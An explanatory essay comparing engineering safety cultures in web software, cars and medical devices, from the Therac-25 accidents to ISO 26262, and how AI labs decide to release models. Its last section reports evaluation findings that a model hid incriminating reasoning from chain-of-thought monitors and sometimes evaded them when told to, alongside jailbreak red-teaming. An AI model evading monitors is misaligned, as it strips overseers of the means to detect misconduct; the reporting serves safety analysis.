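# Which engineering culture AI developers inherited, and how it shapes their safety practice

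## What are the three engineering traditions, and why did they grow apart?

An engineering culture is the shared habits and expectations by which engineers decide what is good enough, who may stop work and whom they must tell about a failure. People who build consumer websites, cars and medical devices make these decisions differently, partly because their products fail in different ways and fall under different laws. AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are young and took many of their habits from older firms. Critics argue that habits from the web are too careless for systems that could do serious damage. Defenders reply that nobody can find the faults in such a system without releasing it and correcting it. Both arguments draw on engineering history from decades before the labs existed.

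Safety engineers use a few ordinary words narrowly. Harm is injury or loss that has happened. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm. A car with worn-out brakes is a hazard even before it hits anything. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Reliability means that a part does what its specification requires, and safety means that nobody gets hurt. A factory gate that closes on schedule every time is reliable, but it is unsafe if nothing detects a person standing under it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, stresses that accidents can happen even when every component works to specification.

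Engineers had a decent reason for treating reliability and safety as the same thing. *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) points out that they could test an electromechanical machine almost exhaustively and remove its design errors before anyone used it. Only random wear remained, so a reliable machine was usually a safe one. Software doesn't wear out, but it does what its programmers wrote even in situations they never thought about, and the same code can be harmless in one machine and deadly in another.

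### Web software: cheap failures and quick repairs

Web developers controlled the copy of the software that their customers used, which earlier software makers had not. In *The Other Road Ahead* (2001), the programmer Paul Graham described this change at Viaweb, a service for building online shops that he and a partner founded in 1995. They ran the software on their own servers instead of selling it for customers to install. A desktop software company might release one or two versions a year, while Viaweb often made three to five releases a day. When a customer phoned with a problem, the programmers could reproduce it on the customer's own data and put out a fix.

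Graham wrote that letting users do the debugging, an old complaint about software companies, was "actually a good plan" for web software. Developers should still test changes before release, the bugs that slip through should be borderline cases that affect few people, and somebody must fix them at once. He also assumed, without much discussion, that a bug would do little damage before it was fixed. That was mostly true for a tool that builds shop pages, although he did expect a company that lost its customers' data to be in serious trouble.

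Facebook applied the same approach to a billion users. *Development and Deployment at Facebook* (Feitelson, Frachtenberg and Beck) describes a company with roughly 1,000 development engineers, three release engineers and no separate testing team. New code took about 20 minutes to reach every server. If it caused problems, engineers could switch the feature off or perform a rollback, which returns a running service to its previous version. New recruits spent six weeks in a "bootcamp" where managers encouraged them to submit code as soon as possible, partly to help them overcome their fear of releasing it. Savor, Douglas and colleagues (2016) list Amazon, Etsy, Flickr, Google and Netflix among the other firms that continuously released small changes.

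The motto that people attach to this culture, "Move fast and break things," comes from Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg (2012) presented it to investors as a company saying in *Zuckerberg Letter to Shareholders in Advance of IPO*. He explained, in the passage that NBC Bay Area reprinted, that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough." He thought most growing companies came to fear mistakes more than lost opportunities.

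Facebook changed the second half of the motto at its developer conference in April 2014, making it "Move fast with stable infra" (infrastructure). Zuckerberg's stated reasons were about speed rather than safety. The Associated Press quoted him as saying that fixing the bugs "was slowing us down". Facebook also made promises to outside developers whose apps depended on it. It would fix major bugs within 48 hours, according to The Next Web (2014), and keep functions such as its login stable for at least two years, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook's "Move Fast, Break Things" Era Is Over*. "Move Fast" was still the first item when the company, by then called Meta, published new values eight years later, Fortune (2022) reported.

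### Cars: from the driver's fault to the maker's duty

Kroll and colleagues recount that when machines injured factory workers in the early twentieth century, owners and designers blamed misuse. Mechanical engineers gradually adopted the principle that if safety depends on the operator doing something, they should build the machine so that it cannot proceed until the operator has done it. A device that enforces such a condition is called an interlock.

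Carmakers were slow to accept the equivalent for cars. In the early 1960s, the industry saw crashes as isolated events caused by reckless drivers and bad roads. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) attacked that view, arguing that car design was also a cause and that society could change it. Its best-known example was the Chevrolet Corvair's tendency to roll over. In 1966, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set safety standards for new cars and required manufacturers to notify owners of safety defects. The agency that grew out of the act is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

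The car industry developed its safety habits under public pressure and then under law, for a product that left the factory for good. A carmaker that had sold half a million cars with a faulty steering column had no quick way to fix them. Software came to cars late, and carmakers treated it as one more component that could fail. The industry's main standard for it, ISO 26262, dates from 2011 and covers functional safety, which means keeping the risk from malfunctioning electronics and software acceptably low.

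### Medical devices and the Therac-25

US law on medical devices took its modern form in 1976, when Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to sort devices by risk and to require some form of clearance before sale. The FDA therefore already had these powers when the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation, came into use. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. No official body carried out a full investigation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits, correspondence and regulators' files.

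The manufacturer was Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. With a French partner, it had already built the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, both older machines with a computer added for convenience. They could run without the computer and kept their hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all of those interlocks, leaving much of the checking to software. The programmers started with code from the Therac-6 and borrowed routines from the Therac-20.

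The machine could deliver either electrons or X-rays, and its central hazard was mechanical. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her 1995 textbook *Safeware*, X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times stronger than electron mode because a filter in the beam's path absorbed most of it. The filter sat on a rotating turntable, and if the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place, the patient received it unfiltered. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 excluded software errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, and gave no justification for the number.

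Operators learned on the job to ignore the machine's warnings. Error messages were mostly bare numbers that the operator's manual did not explain. One therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After most malfunctions, the operator could press "P" to proceed, up to five times in a row. One operator testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible.

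The first known accident happened in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. A woman felt searing heat during treatment and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this could not have happened. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with around 200 in a normal treatment. The physicist also called AECL to ask whether the electron beam could come on without the magnets that spread it, and AECL's engineers called back three days later to say it could not.

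Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine kept pausing and displaying "no dose". The operator kept pressing "P", and the patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL could not reproduce the fault. It guessed that a switch reporting the turntable's position had failed, redesigned that part, and told hospitals that the hazard rate had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000. It sent American users a warning letter without telling them that anyone had been hurt. Canada's radiation regulator asked for an independent interlock on the turntable, but AECL did not install one.

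A third patient, in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn that December. AECL answered the hospital's enquiry with two pages of reasons why its machine could not be responsible, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the claim of a hundred-thousandfold improvement was one reason the staff believed AECL's answer.

The cause began to emerge in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, when an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. She finished within the eight seconds or so that the machine needed to set its magnets. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the routine controlling the beam had stopped checking for changes and kept its X-ray settings. The beam overwhelmed the sensors, so the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and an underdose, and she pressed "P" to proceed.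 The patient died of complications five months later. AECL's engineers spent a day on the machine, could not reproduce the error and, by the hospital physicist's account, said they knew of no other overexposures. Three weeks after the first accident, the same sequence gave a second patient a fatal overdose.

This time the physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator practised the keystrokes until they could trigger the malfunction at will, and found that it depended on typing speed. As an interim remedy, AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to pull the cap off the cursor-up key and tape the switch open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, declared the machine defective and demanded a full plan to correct it.

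In January 1987, while AECL and the FDA were still exchanging drafts of that plan, a sixth patient received an overdose, again in Yakima. The bug was different this time. The program checked the turntable only when a one-byte counter was not zero. It added one to the counter on each pass, so on every 256th pass the counter rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator pressed the "set" button at that moment. The patient was prescribed 86 rads, may have received 8,000 to 10,000, and died in April.

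The FDA now asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop routine use of the machine. In the eventual recall, AECL added hardware that the original design lacked: a circuit that cuts the beam after a single excessive pulse, and an independent sensor for the turntable. Outsiders had requested the sensor after the Hamilton accident in 1985.

### What device makers learned

Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, worked at a centre that used a Therac-20 for teaching. Its fuses blew whenever a new class of students started typing erratically, and Borger traced this to the same bug that had killed the Therac-25 patients in Tyler. The bug was only a nuisance on the older Therac-20 because hardware circuits stopped the beam from turning on. Since nearly the same code was lethal only in the machine without those circuits, Leveson and Turner treat safety as a quality of the whole system, never of the software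 alone.

Their other lessons follow from this. Long use does not prove that code is safe to reuse. The Therac-25 ran correctly tens of thousands of times before it hurt anyone, and AECL mistook that reliability for safety. Fixing individual bugs did not make the machine safe either, since the Yakima bug remained after the Tyler one was fixed. Designers should assume that the software will fail and include an independent safeguard to stop the harm. Manufacturers should investigate reports of injury and tell other users about them. The FDA improved its reporting system and extended its guidance to software, and since 1990 US law has also required hospitals to report incidents.

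The industry may not have absorbed all of this. Thirty years later, Leveson judged the FDA's follow-through weak, noted that overdose accidents in radiation therapy had continued, and complained that engineers still replaced hardware protection with software. Some practices, such as writing the requirements after the design, might be acceptable for websites, but Leveson objected to people promoting them for software that can kill.

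### What separates the traditions

AECL responded to each accident with roughly Graham's method of waiting for a report, finding the bug, patching it and carrying on. The method worked at Viaweb but failed at AECL, partly because the company could not reproduce the errors and did not believe the reports. Better debugging would have protected only the later patients, since the first was burned before AECL had a report to act on.

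The most important difference is therefore whether the consequences of a fault can be reversed. AECL could restore a program but not a patient's arm, and a rollback at Facebook cannot retrieve private messages that have already leaked. Severity comes next, because letting faults happen in order to find them is less acceptable the more serious the worst fault could be. It also matters who bears the harm. Facebook's engineers use Facebook and notice when it breaks, whereas patients cannot inspect the radiation beam treating them and pedestrians never agreed to the design of the car.

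The last variable is whether a regulator must clear a product before its release. Nobody needs permission to launch a website. American carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal standards, and the government checks afterwards. Medical device makers must go through the FDA before sale, but the depth of its review varies a good deal. For the Therac-25, the agency required only a notification that the machine was substantially equivalent to something already on the market, which was a weak test for a design whose main novelty was that it removed familiar protections.

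These variables tend to move together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. They partly separate at Facebook, which held code that touched privacy to a higher standard than the rest even though no regulator approved its releases. Feitelson and colleagues contrast Facebook with internet companies that let any engineer deploy without authorisation, and attribute the difference to the risk of privacy breaches. Web engineers seem to become more careful when they can see that a failure would be serious and permanent, although fear of lawsuits may explain some of this.

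The example also shows that no tradition is uniform. AECL and the clinics that used its Therac-25s both belonged to the medical device tradition, but clinics in Vancouver and Halifax fitted extra protection to their machines, and AECL called Vancouver's addition redundant.

Kroll and colleagues, following the sociologist Susan Silbey, warn against treating culture as an operating system that engineers can install. *Facebook announces a meaningless roster of 'new values'* (Wooden, 2022) reports that Zuckerberg called for a new "cultural operating system" when announcing Meta's values in 2022. Kroll and colleagues argue that culture affects which actions people regard as legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a captain, but does not carry those actions out. Whether the override holds depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

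The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, has one of the best records in engineering. Yet the Navy cut safety work from the overhaul of the USS *Scorpion* to get it back to sea sooner, and lost the submarine in 1968. NASA redesigned the space shuttle's boosters after *Challenger* exploded in 1986. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, recounts how NASA's safety culture stayed flawed, and in 2003 the agency lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*.

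## How do older industries and web companies decide that a product is ready?

Engineers at web companies, carmakers and medical device makers all expect to release products that still contain faults. The industries differ in which faults engineers must find before release, and in who can hold a product back if they haven't looked hard enough. Web companies collect much of their evidence about a product while they are releasing it. Carmakers and medical device makers have to collect most of theirs earlier, and much of it concerns the design rather than the finished product's behavior.

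### Web software: staged release and error budgets

When a programmer submits a change to a large web service, a build system usually assembles the program and automated tests check that it works. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in the company's guidance on running online services, recommends small, self-contained changes because engineers can reverse them more easily. Google's engineers don't expect the tests to catch everything, because test environments differ from the live service and nobody can write a test for every situation that real users create.

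The new version therefore goes first to a small share of users. Engineers call this a canary, after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. Everyone else stays on the old version and serves as the control group. Software compares the two groups on a few measurements, such as response time and the share of requests that fail. If the canary does clearly worse, the system stops the release and rolls it back. Otherwise the new version spreads to more users. In Google's example, a faulty release fails on 20% of the requests it receives. Sending it only 5% of traffic limits the failures to 1% of all requests.

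Choosing the size and length of a canary takes judgement. It should run long enough, and at busy enough times, to receive a representative mix of requests, but a team that releases 20 times a day cannot wait a week for each result. Google suggests tracking no more than about a dozen measurements, partly because operators start to ignore a check that raises too many false alarms. Waze, Google's navigation app, estimated that canaries could prevent a quarter of its incidents (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*, 2019). *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, reports that CloudKitchens, a smaller company that runs kitchens for delivery restaurants, uses canaries for over 80% of its service releases.

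Feature flags give engineers finer control. A flag is a switch in the program that lets a company install new code everywhere but keep it turned off, then turn it on for its own staff, for one region, and so on. A Google Cloud outage in June 2025 shows why flags are useful. According to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reposted, engineers had added a new check to a system called Service Control two weeks earlier and released it region by region. The staged release found nothing wrong because the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change. On 12 June, such a change arrived with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the program crashed in every region. The new code had neither suitable error handling nor a flag, according to the passage of the report that Willison (2025) quoted. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage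 on "unexercised" feature* reports Google's conclusion that a flag would have let its engineers catch the fault before it reached customers. A staged release finds only the faults that early users happen to trigger, which is also why the Therac-25 treated many patients before it hurt one.

Companies use the same machinery for A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a product to comparable groups of users and see which does better. Google describes canarying as effectively an A/B test, but engineers usually run a canary to find out whether a change breaks anything, while product managers usually run an A/B test to find out which version brings more clicks, sales or returning visitors. In both cases they learn only about what they chose to measure, so a change that raised sales but badly upset a few users would win an A/B test unless someone had also measured how users felt.

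Google's reliability engineers also agree in advance how often a service may fail. Product managers set a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding, and the remaining 0.1% is the error budget. In Thurgood's (2018) *Example Error Budget Policy*, a service that receives a million requests in four weeks can fail 1,000 of them. Measured in time, 99.9% availability allows 43.2 minutes of failure in a 30-day month, or 8.76 hours in a year (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016, *Site Reliability Engineering*).

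Developers can keep releasing changes while some of the budget remains. Once it is spent, Thurgood's model policy halts all changes except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent problems until the service meets its target again. If a single incident uses more than a fifth of the four-week budget, the team must write a postmortem. Disagreements go to the chief technology officer. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, so halting changes is an effective way to prevent more outages.

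Google's *Embracing Risk* says engineers should meet a service's reliability target but exceed it only slightly, because reliability beyond what users need is waste. Someone whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell whether a website works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time, so the extra reliability costs money and slows down new features without helping anyone. For a service that earns $1 million, the chapter values an improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% at $900 and advises against spending more than that. After Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower target than its business products because YouTube was still changing quickly. A team that has trouble launching new features may even lower its target.

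This is a sensible way to manage outages, and it is stricter than "move fast and break things" suggests, because reliability engineers get an agreed reason to stop a launch. As Google acknowledges, it works only if they have the authority to do so. The bigger limitation is that the budget normally gives every failed request the same weight. In the same chapter's example of a contacts app, engineers should quickly fix profile pictures that sometimes fail to load, but they may need to take the whole service down if it shows one user's private contacts to another. No number of missing pictures is equivalent to that leak, so engineers have to deal with it outside the budget.

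### Cars: rating a hazard before building the system

Carmakers that follow ISO 26262 begin by working out how a planned system could hurt someone. Engineers list the system's functions and go through each one with guide words such as "no", "more", "unintended" and "late". For brakes, they identify malfunctions such as no braking, too much braking, and unintended braking. They pair each malfunction with driving situations, since losing the brakes in a car park is much less serious than on a motorway.

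They give each pair three ratings:

- Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive.
- Exposure is how often drivers find themselves in the situation. For most drivers, E1 means less than once a year, and E4 means almost every drive.
- Controllability is whether the people involved could still avoid the harm. At C1, at least 99% of drivers could; at C2, at least 90%; and at C3, fewer than 90%.

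A table in the standard converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, in effect by adding them up. The maximum of ten (S3, E4 and C3) gives level D, the strictest. Nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. Six or less gives "QM", for quality management, which means the company's normal quality procedures are enough. A malfunction that could kill someone can still be rated QM if the situation is very rare and most drivers could cope with it.

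At this stage, the engineers don't consider how likely the part is to fail, because they are trying to find out how dependable it needs to be. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* contrasts this with the older industrial standard IEC 61508, whose levels involve only the probability of failure.

ENSEMBLE was a European project on platooning, in which trucks drive in a convoy with linked controls. Its *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept* (2022) examines what would happen if the last truck, travelling at 90 km/h with another vehicle one second behind it, braked for no reason, slowing by 3.5 metres per second every second.

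A vehicle braking at a constant rate a from speed v needs v²/2a to stop, which is about 89 metres for the truck. The vehicle behind starts 25 metres back and covers nearly 39 metres during the 1.55 seconds that ENSEMBLE allowed for its driver to react. That leaves about 75 metres to stop. ENSEMBLE calculated that the driver would have to brake at about 4.2 m/s² and judged that over 99% of drivers could do this.

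Full braking is far more dangerous. At 8 m/s², the truck stops in 39 metres and leaves the vehicle behind it only about 25 metres to stop. The following driver would have to brake at more than 12 m/s², which is beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. ENSEMBLE placed braking harder than 8 m/s² in C3, so the same motorway situation reaches level D.

| Unintended braking at 90 km/h | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
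|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s², next vehicle at least 1 second behind | S3 | E4 | C1 | B |
| 3.5 m/s², next vehicle less than 1 second behind | S3 | E3 | C1 | A |
| Over 8 m/s², next vehicle at least 1 second behind | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |

The vehicle that follows more closely gets a lower level, even though its driver has less time to react, because the engineers assumed that such short gaps are less common and reduced the exposure rating. Changing any rating by one step usually changes the level, and experienced analysts don't always agree on judgements like this one. To make ratings more consistent, the engineering association SAE published *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), which gives a method and example results for systems that control a vehicle's motion.

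ENSEMBLE's engineers kept the platooning software at level B by limiting what it could do. If the software requested braking above 3.5 m/s², the truck's braking system, which had to meet level D, would not deliver it. AECL left this kind of independent protection out of the Therac-25. The engineers also analysed a more ambitious design in which no drivers were responsible for the following trucks. Nobody in those trucks could step in after a failure, and ten of the sixteen safety goals were rated level D.

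### What level D requires

For electronic hardware, the level D target is less than one dangerous random failure per 100 million hours of operation. Engineers can estimate this rate from failure data on each component, much as an insurer estimates deaths from mortality tables.

Software has no equivalent of those tables. A chip can fail at random as it ages, but a program with a bug fails whenever the conditions that trigger the bug arise. How often that happens depends on how people use the product, and finding one bug gives developers little idea how many remain. ISO 26262 therefore prescribes how to develop software instead of setting a failure rate for it. At level D, developers trace each safety requirement through to code and tests, and follow coding rules that ban error-prone constructions. The standard also strongly recommends tests showing that each condition in a decision can change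 the outcome by itself. An assessor independent of the managers responsible for releasing the product reviews the work.

All of this makes some kinds of mistake less likely and leaves a record that outsiders can check, but it doesn't prove that the software is safe. AECL could not offer as much for the code it had carried over from older machines.

### Harm without a fault

A car can also hurt people when every part works as designed. A camera may miss a pedestrian in an unusual posture or mistake a shadow for an obstacle. Missing a pedestrian in one image may not matter, but missing them in a series of images as the car approaches a crossing could be fatal. A separate standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that arise without the faults ISO 26262 addresses. It is especially relevant to systems that use sensors to interpret their surroundings.

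Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone has identified them. They deal with known hazards by improving the system or restricting where it operates, and they search for unknown ones with simulations and road tests. Since they can never show that they have found every hazard, they must argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe for its intended use. The standard lists topics the argument must address but doesn't set a road test that every vehicle has to pass.

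ISO/PAS 8800, which deals with AI in road vehicles, followed in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. The specification extends the methods of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to questions such as whether the training data covers the conditions in which the car will drive. Engineers cannot trace a requirement to particular lines of code in a neural network, so they must rely more on evidence about data and measured performance, and on safeguards outside the network.

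Carmakers can sell cars in the United States without following any of these standards. They certify their own models to separate federal standards, which mostly cover how the finished vehicle performs, for example in a crash or a braking test. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some cars and tests them, and it can order a recall if it finds a defect.

Under the European Union's type-approval system, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The authority bases its decision on tests by an official technical service, and it also checks that the factory keeps building what it approved. For electronically controlled brakes and steering, the manufacturer has to show the assessors its safety analysis as well as the working system. European assessors can therefore spot weak reasoning before the first sale, whereas American regulators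 may see it only when they investigate a defect.

### Medical devices: managing risk and asking permission

Medical device makers follow ISO 14971, a general standard for risk management. A manufacturer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, looks for hazards in normal use and foreseeable misuse, and estimates how likely and how serious each harm would be. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer must consider a safer design first, then a protective device, and finally warnings and training. The Therac-25's error messages were warnings, the weakest of these remedies, while the turntable interlock that Canada's regulator requested would have been a protective device.

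Some risk remains after this. The manufacturer can accept it if the medical benefits are greater, which is why a machine that exposes patients to dangerous radiation can be acceptable. Google's engineers also weigh failures against benefits when they set an error budget, but they mostly compare lost requests with new features. A device maker has to consider how an injury would affect a patient.

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, classifies software by the worst harm its failure could contribute to. Class A means no injury, class B means non-serious injury, and class C means death or serious injury. Engineers must assume that the software will fail when they choose a class, so a tiny failure probability like AECL's would not lower it. A manufacturer can lower the class only by pointing to protection outside the software. The Therac-20's hardware circuits might therefore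 have qualified its code for a lower class than nearly the same code in the Therac-25.

The class determines how much work the developers must do and document. For class A, they mainly specify what the software should do and test the finished product. Class B adds a documented architecture and tests of how the parts fit together, and class C adds a detailed design for each software unit.

In the United States, the manufacturer may then need permission from the FDA, which divides devices into three classes of its own. Most devices in the lowest class can go on sale without a review. Most in the middle class take the same route as the Therac-25, a notification of substantial equivalence. Novel devices with low or moderate risk can take a separate route called De Novo. Devices in the highest class, such as implanted pacemakers, generally need premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence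 of safety and effectiveness, usually including clinical data.

The FDA also regulates how device companies work. On 2 February 2026, its Quality Management System Regulation took effect and replaced most of the agency's earlier quality rules with an international standard, ISO 13485. Companies must plan and review their designs, verify that the product matches its specification, and validate that it meets users' needs. Validation matters because a product can match its specification but still not meet users' needs if the specification is wrong.

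The new rule also lets FDA inspectors read internal audits and records of management reviews, which the old rule largely exempted from inspection. Inspectors can now check whether managers knew about a problem and ignored it. But the exemption was meant to encourage candour, so some companies may now write less frank audits.

### What testing can and cannot prove

Testing alone could not justify releasing most of these products. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ times per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After n hours of testing with no failures, engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have given that result less than a 5% chance. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 3/n failures per hour.

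Engineers would need about 300 million hours of testing without a failure to demonstrate the level D hardware target of one failure per 100 million hours. That is more than 34,000 years for one car driving day and night, or 34 years for 1,000 cars. If one failure occurred, they would need about 470 million hours in total. The calculation assumes that the test resembles real use and that nobody changes the system, so strictly, engineers would have to restart the test after a software update.

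By the same rule, 30,000 treatments without an accident would have shown only that the Therac-25's accident rate was probably below one in 10,000. Testing AECL's figure of one in a hundred billion for a wrong energy setting would have required about 300 billion trials without that error.

Testing works better for more common harms. In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, the transport engineer Steven Shladover estimates that US drivers have an injury-causing crash about once in 61,000 hours and a fatal one about once in 3.6 million. A company could show that its driverless cars injure people no more often than human drivers do by running them for about 183,000 hours without an injury-causing crash. A hundred cars running continuously could log those hours in 11 weeks. The equivalent test for fatal crashes would take them more than 12 years.

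Web companies can accumulate hours of use much faster. If ten million people use a new feature for an hour a day, they reach 300 million hours in a month. Releasing a product at that scale can expose failures so rare that no affordable test programme would find them, which is probably the best argument for learning through release. But users bear the risk in the meantime, and engineers learn only from failures that somebody notices.

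Makers of cars and medical devices get around the arithmetic partly by splitting one safety claim into smaller ones. Suppose a controller has a one in 10,000 chance of failing dangerously in any hour, and so does a separate monitor that can shut it down. If the two fail independently, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in 100 million. Engineers can support each one in 10,000 claim with about 30,000 hours of testing, which ten test rigs could complete in just over four months.

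Safety then depends on whether the failures are independent. Two circuits that share a power supply can fail together, and so can two programs written by different people from the same mistaken specification. A monitor that broke last month without anyone noticing gives no protection either, which is why many systems test their safeguards every time they start. Engineers can find these weaknesses only by studying the design.

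Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, not simply because the planes don't crash during tests. Engineers still test how an engine copes with a bird strike, but the result is only one part of their case that the aircraft is safe.

Arguments from design have a weakness too, because they cover only the hazards that somebody considered. AECL's analysis of the Therac-25 left out software errors. Feakins and colleagues also warn about "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that only confirms what a company already wanted to do. Shladover's proposal in Scientific American would guard against this by combining arguments from design with measurements. Developers of driverless cars would have to submit a safety case to regulators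 before deployment and support it with data from supervised driving on real roads.

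## How do AI labs decide to release a model?

Shladover proposed that makers of driverless cars should have to submit a safety case to regulators. AI labs now write similar arguments about their models but submit them mainly to their own executives. The rest of their release procedure combines habits from web software with a form of hazard analysis.

### From a trained model to the public

Web developers know roughly what a new feature does because they designed it, but an AI lab has to test a model after training to find out what it can do. Release decisions therefore start with capability tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins with automated tests, for each of which the company sets in advance a score that indicates possible danger. If the results leave doubt, experts may carry out slower studies, including laboratory work in biology. Testers use a version of the model that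 almost never refuses a request, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. They treat the results as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to work with it.

Medical device makers reason similarly when they assume their software will fail and ask how much harm could follow. Carmakers, however, rate hazards before they build the system, while the design is still cheap to change. By the time a lab can measure a model's capabilities, it has usually paid for most of the training.

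The next step is red teaming, in which people or programs attack the model to make it misbehave. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) of the model reports that internal and outside testers searched for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Engineers also repeated attacks that worked in earlier rounds of testing. Web developers call this regression testing, and it mainly catches old faults that have come back.

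Much of OpenAI's evidence came from comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A canary release relies on the same kind of comparison, and so did the FDA when it cleared the Therac-25 as equivalent to an older machine. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But Astra was also much better at hacking, so half as many incidents would not necessarily mean half the risk.

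Labs then add safeguards around the model. OpenAI monitored all external use of Astra that involved tools, such as running programs. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), ChatGPT might ask a user to review a flagged action, while a task running through OpenAI's developer interface would stop. OpenAI warned that the monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

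This step most resembles an interlock on a machine. As with the controller and its monitor in a car, the protection depends on how independent the monitor is from the model. OpenAI's monitors are not fully independent, because they rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. However, OpenAI had other evidence that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

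After an internal review, the lab publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and risks. It usually does this when it releases the model, but sometimes later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its first model card (Google's term for a system card) about three weeks later. OpenAI published Astra's card at launch and revised it twice that month. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about Dots, a new line of always-on agents powered by Astra.

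A system card can be candid, as the findings on monitoring show, but it resembles detailed release notes more than an application to the FDA, because outsiders normally read it after the release decision has been made. A device maker that gives a cleared product a major new use generally has to go back to the FDA, whereas OpenAI's framework calls for a new internal review when added features make the earlier reports out of date.

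Labs often release a model in stages. OpenAI gave Astra first to businesses so that they could fix their own vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Anthropic had earlier restricted its Mythos model in a similar way. OpenAI staged the release mainly because it already believed that Astra was dangerous in the wrong hands and wanted to give defenders a head start, whereas a canary release, which also starts with a small group of users, is meant to reveal faults.

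### How a safety framework works as a gate

A lab's safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what it must do if it finds them. OpenAI's covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two thresholds in each area, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

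At OpenAI, staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. If the group finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it also examines a report on the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

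The logic resembles a carmaker's integrity levels, because a more serious hazard triggers stricter requirements. OpenAI also chooses its categories partly by whether the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and reversibility also separates a web outage from a radiation overdose. But its severity threshold is far higher. One likely death is enough for a carmaker's top severity rating, whereas OpenAI's framework covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company handles smaller harms through other policies.

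The required level of assurance is also vague. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but its framework has no numerical target like the one for level D hardware and no detailed list of methods like the one for level D software. For this reason, the critical analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's advisory group also lacks the independence of a level D assessor, since it consists of insiders and the leadership can reject its advice.

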